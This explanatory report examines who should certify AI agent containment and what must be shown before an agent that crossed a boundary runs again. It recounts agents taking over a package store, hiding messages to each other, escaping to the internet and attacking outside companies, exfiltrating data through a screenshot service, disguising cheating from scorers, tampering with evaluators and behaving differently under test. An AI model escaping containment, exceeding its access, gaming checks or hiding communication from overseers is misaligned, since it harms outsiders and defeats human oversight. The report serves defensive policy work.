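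Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman offered. Transluce itself states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

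A delay in publication is often harmless for a research report but could be dangerous after a containment failure. A certifier would therefore need the right to warn the company's security staff and any victims immediately, whatever happens to its report.

More seriously, Transluce's terms bar it from publishing results about internal-only models, though it will study at least one. If it found a problem like the one behind the July attack, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't tell the public.

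None of the four assessments tests containment as a whole. METR's planned work on monitors comes closest. There is reason to expect it to be useful, because earlier in 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Are private evaluators independent and capable enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR lacks the necessary independence and staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would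 probably have to turn down the audit.

Gyges is right about authority, since a bank supervisor's power comes from the law and METR's comes from an agreement. The objection about independence is less convincing, because METR has published conclusions that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to dislike. METR also wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

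Larger firms have different conflicts of interest. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture has far more staff than METR and could more easily pay damages, but in December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large organisations. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough that one partnership may not make it dependent, but an outsider would want to know how much the partnership is worth.

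A certifier may also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Agents crossed boundaries in tests at Irregular and AISI, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had reported such incidents with its models. Anyone who uses a capable agent to attack a barrier needs a second barrier around the test, and someone else should check that second barrier before the test starts.

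It would be better to bar an evaluator from certifying an environment it built or runs than to disqualify every evaluator that has had an incident. Blanket disqualification would leave few candidates and reward organisations that don't look for incidents. Irregular can usefully investigate its own part in the summer's events, as IT Brief New Zealand reported it was doing, but another organisation should decide whether its repaired environment is safe.

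Skilled testers are scarce. A tester needs a realistic network, people who understand both agents and security, and a version of the newest model with reduced safeguards, which only the developer can supply. The network alone can take months to build, as Zero Energy did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If so, the work takes even more people. Apollo's single pilot at OpenAI takes six people for four months, or two person-years.

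As a result, a few evaluators work for several competing developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This lets METR compare companies, but a problem its methods miss could go unnoticed at all four.

### What accreditation would add

Accreditation bodies judge certifiers and laboratories against international standards, three of which are relevant here.

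ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Such a body may not design or sell what it certifies, or advise the client on it. The person who makes the final certification decision must not have carried out the evaluation. The body must also be able to suspend or withdraw a certificate, and must have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. Under these rules, Irregular could not have certified its own test environment.

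ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to have competent staff, suitable equipment and valid methods, and to monitor their results, where possible by comparing them with those of other laboratories. A containment scheme could have a laboratory accredited under 17025 attack the barrier and a separate body accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 decide whether the results justify a certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets extra requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, including how much their auditors must know about AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited certifier, had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. These certificates normally last three years, so Anthropic's was presumably valid when Claude attacked real companies through Irregular's open connection. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a sandbox, so the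 attacks don't necessarily mean that Schellman made a mistake.

No certifier or laboratory appears to be accredited for agent containment. An accreditation body approves them for a defined scope, usually a particular standard or test method, and there is no agreed containment test. It is also unclear how an accreditation body could judge testers who know far more about agents than it does.

One way to test the applicants would be to plant several weaknesses in a dummy network, give each applicant an identical copy and count how many weaknesses they find. The first scope could be narrow, such as testing whether a gateway leaks.

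Accreditation doesn't remove the conflict of interest that arises when the client chooses and pays the certifier, or guarantee that the certifier will notice fraud. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The threat of liability gives certifiers a strong reason to be careful, but it could also make insurers reluctant to cover anyone who certifies agents without reliable data on how often they escape.

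### Government institutes

AISI has shown more of the necessary skill than any other public body. It built a test hard enough to separate one generation of models from the next, and it published an unflattering account of its own incident. It also doesn't need developers' money. But it generally depends on them for access to unreleased models, and it appears to have no power to stop a run at a private company.

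Governments have conflicts of interest too, because they want their AI companies to succeed and many buy from them. They are also hard to sue. US law, for example, bars most claims over officials' discretionary decisions, so someone harmed by an escaped agent would probably get nothing from a government institute that had wrongly approved the sandbox.

Smaller countries could share the work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US, addresses third-party evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). If members agreed on a method, one country might accept another's results instead of repeating an expensive test. For now, the network works on the science of evaluation and doesn't license anyone.

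### Grading how thoroughly an auditor has looked

A pass alone doesn't show how hard the auditor looked for faults. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that would show this. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest involves continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and his colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

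This would help readers of a containment certificate. The METR and Redwood inquiry, with six days on site and a period that OpenAI chose, would rank near the bottom of such a scale however good the investigators were. But the level only describes how thorough the audit was, and a very thorough audit can find that a sandbox is terrible. A certificate would therefore need to state both how strong the barrier was and how closely auditors had examined it.

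*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) points out that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both a system's outcomes and the process of building and running it. Certifying containment requires checking both. At OpenAI, an auditor would have had to attack the network to find the flaw in Artifactory and read the company's policies to find the confusion over who could stop a run.

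Evaluators have begun to standardise the conditions under which they work. Transluce will document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This would let readers compare the access evaluators had for two favourable reports, though it doesn't grade anyone's safety.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's inquiry at OpenAI, thinks talk of auditing is ahead of the science. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. The argument is strong for claims about a model's intentions but weaker for containment, because an auditor can often check whether a gateway blocks traffic without knowing the model's intentions. A certifier could begin with containment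 claims while research on the harder ones continues.

### The FIPS 140 comparison

Cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, have to meet the FIPS 140 standard in the United States. Since 1995, private labs have tested the modules and the government has decided whether to approve them.

The vendor of a cryptographic module chooses and pays a private laboratory that NIST has accredited under ISO/IEC 17025. The laboratory tests the module and sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Government reviewers question the laboratory about its findings and, if satisfied, add the module to a public list with its exact version and a security level from 1 to 4. The validation normally lasts five years. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules,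 so vendors have a reason to pay for the tests.

Much of this would suit containment. A laboratory may be tempted to go easy on a client to get repeat business, but an official whom the client doesn't pay reads the report. The government needs only enough experts to review the tests, not to carry them all out. The public list would also solve the problem of vague certificates like CodeWall's, because a buyer could look up who tested what. Parts of a containment system, such as the gateway and the stop switch, are ordinary enough to test this way.

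The scheme would be far too slow if a government copied it unchanged. Vendors have often waited more than a year for the government's review, longer than a containment result would stay current. When a vendor fixes a flaw, the new version also needs its own review. NIST has a quicker route for security fixes, but customers may still have to choose between a validated module and a repaired one. An operator that finds a hole in its sandbox should be able to close it without losing its certificate.

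FIPS 140 also covers modules that vendors sell in many identical copies, whereas a laboratory's test network is unique and may change every week. And FIPS 140 laboratories mostly check a module against listed requirements, which can miss an unexpected weakness. In 2017 researchers found that an Infineon code library generated keys that attackers could crack using only public information. The library had been in use for years, including in devices validated under FIPS 140-2. An agent trying to escape will look for overlooked flaws of this kind.

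Finally, governments enforce the scheme through their purchasing rules, which don't apply to models that exist only for research, so a containment scheme would need a law requiring it.

These problems suggest a modified split. The government would approve a laboratory's barrier design and the tester's method once. An accredited tester would then attack the barrier before each new model ran, and report within days. Officials would review a sample of the reports afterwards and could suspend the tester or the approval. Officials wouldn't read every report in advance, so some bad ones would get through, but that seems acceptable in exchange for results that apply to the model in use.

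### Who should decide after an agent has crossed a boundary?

The decision is hardest when an agent has already got out and its developer wants to run it again.

A developer can argue that it understands the failure best and can act fastest. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, whereas an outside body would have needed time to learn how the tests worked. Companies might also search less carefully for incidents if reporting one meant handing over control, a concern that influenced how METR wrote its report. But OpenAI had all the advantages of a developer on 7 July, and its restart led to the attack on Hugging Face.

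An outside evaluator has no launch date to meet. If it is already embedded at the company, it can examine the evidence within days, and it may have seen similar failures elsewhere. It is also more likely to investigate what the agents were trying to do, as METR did, and not just which software was faulty. But an evaluator that the company can dismiss is in a weak position to forbid anything.

The main argument for a government body is that it could represent outsiders affected by a test. Hugging Face and the maintainers on GitHub never agreed to take part in one, and neither the developer nor its chosen evaluator represents them. A government body could hear from victims, demand records from suppliers such as Irregular and apply the same rule to competing companies. If OpenAI had reported its early-July breach to such a body, officials might have connected it with Hugging Face's intrusion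 before OpenAI did on 20 July. The main drawback is that most governments have few people who could judge the technical evidence, and a slow decision could delay harmless work.

Restarting a run should require more agreement than stopping one, because a mistaken restart can harm strangers, while an unnecessary stop delays the developer and costs it money. The developer, an outside evaluator and a government body should each be able to stop a run, but the developer shouldn't be able to restart one alone. If the agent reached only the developer's own systems, the evaluator's agreement should be enough to restart. If it reached anyone else's, the government body should decide, using the evaluator's tests.

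Based on the facts in OpenAI's August report, the restart on 7 July would have needed an evaluator's agreement, and any restart after the attack on Hugging Face would have needed the government's. The evaluator should also decide which rule applies, because a developer would be tempted to classify an incident as internal.

No government body appears to have this power yet, and even the annual audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028. In the meantime, a company could agree to show its embedded evaluator its evidence for restarting a run and let the evaluator publish any objection before the run resumes, though an objection wouldn't prevent the company from going ahead.

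## What should be shown before an agent that crossed a boundary runs again?

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after it discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, its package store. Just after midnight that night, agents were back on the internet. A good rule for resuming would have prevented this restart based only on what OpenAI's staff knew or could have found out at the time.

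### What OpenAI could have known on 7 July

According to OpenAI's log, responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt Artifactory online by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. They had fixed the flaw that let agents become administrators. In May, though, agents had reached the internet differently, by getting Artifactory to fetch outside pages for them. Responders also restricted the requests agents could send, but on 8 July agents got out through another, previously unknown flaw.

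Staff could not fairly have been expected to find that flaw in two days, but they still had good reasons to wait. Agents had already exploited Artifactory in two ways, so a third was plausible. The agents had held administrator access since 26 June, which left nine days of activity to reconstruct. On-call staff knew that agents were exchanging messages through the store, and nobody had established why they were attacking it.

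The three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July could be a further warning. OpenAI's log does not record who made them, but if agents did, they were still looking for a way out less than 12 hours after the rebuild.

None of this showed that another escape was coming, but the unanswered questions should have been enough to keep the agents off, because waiting would only have delayed some evaluations.

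### Published rules on resuming

Practice 7 in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". An operator therefore has to check the boundary and improve it, not just restore the old setup. The wording covers agent activity in general, so an operator who replaced the model that escaped would still have to check.

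The practice would have applied on 5 July, even though the damage was still internal, because the agencies' definition of a control incident includes events that affect no outsider. The NSA (2026) press release is less clear, since it describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A laboratory that relied on it might decide that losing control of its own package store didn't count. That would be a mistake, because the best time to prevent an attack on an outsider is while the problem is still internal.

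Two requirements in OWASP's standard for penetration-testing platforms are also relevant to restarting an agent. AL-025 covers authorising, changing and reauthorising an autonomy level, and AL-026 covers investigating incidents and adjusting the level afterwards. They suggest a useful middle course, in which an agent that could complete whole attacks alone resumes with a person approving its steps. Both are mandatory only from Tier 2, so a vendor claiming Tier 1 does not have to meet them.

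After the July attack, OpenAI began deciding separately whether to clear each workload, with conditions on its environment, network access, prompt, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations, and it kept ExploitGym switched off. This is much more careful than the restart on 7 July, but OpenAI's report doesn't state the criteria a workload must meet. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a cleared workload's sandbox has withstood an attack or a manager merely approved the workload.

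Raftari proposes the most demanding conditions for resuming testing. The new controls must address the mechanism that failed, and a supervised attack must have confirmed that the revised boundary holds. The evidence has to cover the whole chain of causes, since fixing only the last flaw an agent used may leave the others in place.

Raftari also treats permission as a lease that can run out. The system allows an action only if

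in scope × on the allowlist × below the risk limit × lease valid = 1

Each term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure blocks the action. If every control incident cancelled the lease, agents would stay off until someone issued a new lease. At OpenAI in June, the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. Raftari's framework is untested, but this part is simple enough to adopt now.

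### What does the permission cover?

Deciding only whether a model may run again does not address what earlier agents left behind. If OpenAI had banned only its research model on 13 July, another model could still have used the keys left in Artifactory, as one did on 19 July.

Permission for an environment has the opposite weakness, because the agents in it change. The agents that started the new message board on 8 July had been in training while the old board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. The rebuild erased the old messages but not what the model had learned. Later models may also learn about the attack from published reports, so a tester should assume they know the earlier agents' methods.

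An environment can also become unsafe without being changed. On 19 July, agents adapted a published method of exploiting a recently disclosed Linux flaw and gained full control of the machine they were running on. The same machine might have passed a test before the flaw became public.

It is therefore better to certify a model and its environment together, including the harness. If a model passes a test in ChatGPT's harness and then runs in a bare research harness, the result no longer applies.

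The agent's saved notes and skills need checking too. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes an open-source harness that keeps skills the model writes. An agent found a way around the rules of its task, used it despite an instruction not to, and saved it for later. The harness then improved the workaround. An operator could restart such an agent with the same model and harness code and still get one more dangerous than it originally tested.

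*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) turns this into a general rule. An agent's authority depends on evidence, which counts only while the conditions behind it hold. A change in the model, tools or surroundings can therefore reduce what an agent may do, even if the agent is the same. Changes that affect only whether a task is feasible need not affect the agent's authority. This exception is necessary because laboratories change something almost every day. But the operator will be tempted to call every change minor, so it should list in advance which changes end the permission.

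Certifying the organisation can't replace this evidence, because a well-managed company can still have a sandbox that an agent can escape. But OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert, so an operator should also have to show that someone will stop the agent when an alert is raised. Permission to run again should cover one model, in one harness and environment, for one kind of task.

### Evidence that the repair works

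A root-cause finding is convincing if it predicts when the failure will happen. A tester could remove the causes OpenAI names, such as impossible tasks and messages between agents, one at a time and see whether agents attack the barrier less often. If they attack just as often after a supposed cause is removed, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Raftari proposes an experiment like this that varies whether tasks can be solved, how much time and computing power agents get, which tools they have, whether they can share files, and whether the environment matches its description.

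The operator also needs to know what a restart will load. Starting on 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted test program in Artifactory's store with its own version. If OpenAI had restarted one of the test's target machines, the machine could have fetched the agent's version and run it automatically. OpenAI found no sign that this happened. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Before running agents again, an operator should have a list of what they created, replaced or used in this way, and should rebuild from copies that agents could never reach.

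The next step is to repeat the original conditions in a safe replica, with the same model, harness, tasks and number of agents. The replica needs dummy websites and must have no route to the real internet. It is hard to know how long the trial should run. After the restart on 7 July, agents reached the internet within about a day. But agents wrote their first known file to Artifactory on 20 April and didn't use Artifactory to reach the internet until 26 May, 36 days later. A two-day trial could have caught the July escape but missed the one in May.

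OpenAI can't repeat the original test exactly because the research model is locked away, but it can replay the agents' recorded requests against the repaired system. That would show whether the old attacks still work, but it wouldn't reveal new ones.

People who did not build the controls should run these tests, because builders tend to check the routes they already had in mind. Raftari's list of routes to try includes package managers, logging services, screenshot services and messages hidden in file names. In July, OpenAI's agents had a screenshot service open a page that fetched confidential data, then read the data from the resulting picture.

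After these tests, the agent could return to limited use and be given more authority as evidence builds up. The trial has to include some hard tasks, because a month without incident on easy ones would be weak evidence of how the agent handles an impossible one.

Supervision during this period may also be too slow. Raftari recommends comparing the shortest time in which an agent could do harm with the time needed to notice and stop it. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35, and by 04:38 Hugging Face's server had disclosed internal settings, including credentials. OpenAI's new rules allow roughly an hour for severe alerts, which is enough to limit the damage but not to prevent the first break-in, so the barrier has to hold without human help.

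### Why good behaviour in a retest is weak evidence

A repaired agent that stays within its limits when rerun may still be unsafe. Findings from 2026 suggest that operators can't count on agents to behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. The July agents, for example, tried to disguise their cheating because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts. OpenAI adds that some tried to put malicious code into the evaluator's container or print text that would mislead the evaluator. It found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, which is somewhat reassuring, but people can read only a small share of the transcripts.

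A single good run can also be luck, as Anthropic found when it reran the research model that had stopped its own attack.

These cases don't prove that any agent has behaved well to win permission to run again, but a small calculation shows how much even the possibility matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent is still dangerous, that a safe agent always passes the retest, and that a dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't realise it is being tested. After a pass, the chance that the agent is dangerous falls to about 17% (0.2 ÷ 1.2).

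Now suppose a dangerous agent recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It passes in 84% of cases (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a pass lowers the chance that it is dangerous only from 50% to about 46% (0.84 ÷ 1.84), so the operator learns almost nothing. Retests are still worth running because a failure would be conclusive in both examples.

It is better to judge whether the barrier holds. Raftari would count a test as successful only if harm stays limited while the agent keeps searching for a way out. Testers can tell the agent to try to escape, so that it doesn't pass simply by behaving well. It might still hold back, which is another reason to replay old attacks and have human experts try new ones.

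### How pathogen laboratories reopen

The US Federal Select Agent Program already decides when a dangerous facility may resume work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme, which regulates "select agents", meaning pathogens and toxins such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory's registration lasts up to three years and covers particular pathogens, people, places and kinds of work. The laboratory needs approval to change any of these, so the programme in effect certifies the combination of all four, as a containment scheme for AI agents should.

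The government can also suspend a registration. In July 2019 the CDC halted this work at the US Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, because of problems that included wastewater treatment and staff training. The Army said nothing dangerous had escaped. The CDC allowed limited work to resume in November and full operation in March 2020.

AI regulators could follow the CDC's example in this case, where it acted on weak containment without waiting for an escape and let the laboratory resume work in stages. Under a similar rule, the takeover of Artifactory would have been enough to suspend OpenAI's cyber evaluations in early July.

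The comparison is limited because an agent, unlike bacteria, can search its containment for flaws and leave instructions for later agents. A repaired sandbox may therefore face an agent that knows how the sandbox failed before, whereas a repaired ventilation filter faces much the same threat as it did before. Eight months would also be a very long suspension for AI, because the operator might have replaced the model several times by then. A faster process would need testers and a replica ready before an incident.

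### A sample decision record

A written decision to resume should be short enough for a customer or a victim to read. Raftari's authorisation record includes the model version, approved targets, tools, stop conditions and responsible people. The *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a template for recording how much independence an AI system has in security work, adds the decision's expiry date and the events that reopen it.

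The example below draws on both. It concerns a hypothetical penetration-testing agent that strayed from an online retailer's shop into a payment company's systems.

| Entry | Decision |
|---|---|
| Agent | One named model in one version of the vendor's harness, for testing online shops |
| Finding | The agent took over the shop's server, found a password there and logged in to the payment company. The harness checked addresses in the vendor's own traffic but not in connections that began on the shop's server. |
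| Repair | The agent can no longer type free commands on a server it has taken over. It chooses from fixed actions, and the harness checks every address. The vendor has deleted the agent's saved notes, and the payment company has changed its password. |
| Test | An outside tester ran the agent 60 times against a copy of the shop with a dummy payment company. It tried to reach the dummy in 20 runs and failed each time. A replay of the original attack also failed. |
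| Remaining risk | After only 20 attempts, the barrier's true failure rate could be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent). The tester did not try other types of shop. |
| Permission | Three named customers. A person approves every move to another machine. |
| Decision-maker | The vendor's head of security, with written agreement from the tester and each customer. A government body should decide instead once one has the power, because the agent reached an outsider. |
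| Expiry | After 30 days, or immediately if the model, harness or list of actions changes, someone discloses a relevant flaw, or the agent gets out of scope again |

The record should include the 20 attempts even though the barrier blocked them, because they show that the agent still tries to leave its scope, which is why a person has to approve each move. If the vendor switches to a newer model after two weeks, the permission ends that day, and the tester has to run the new model against the replica before using it on a customer's systems.
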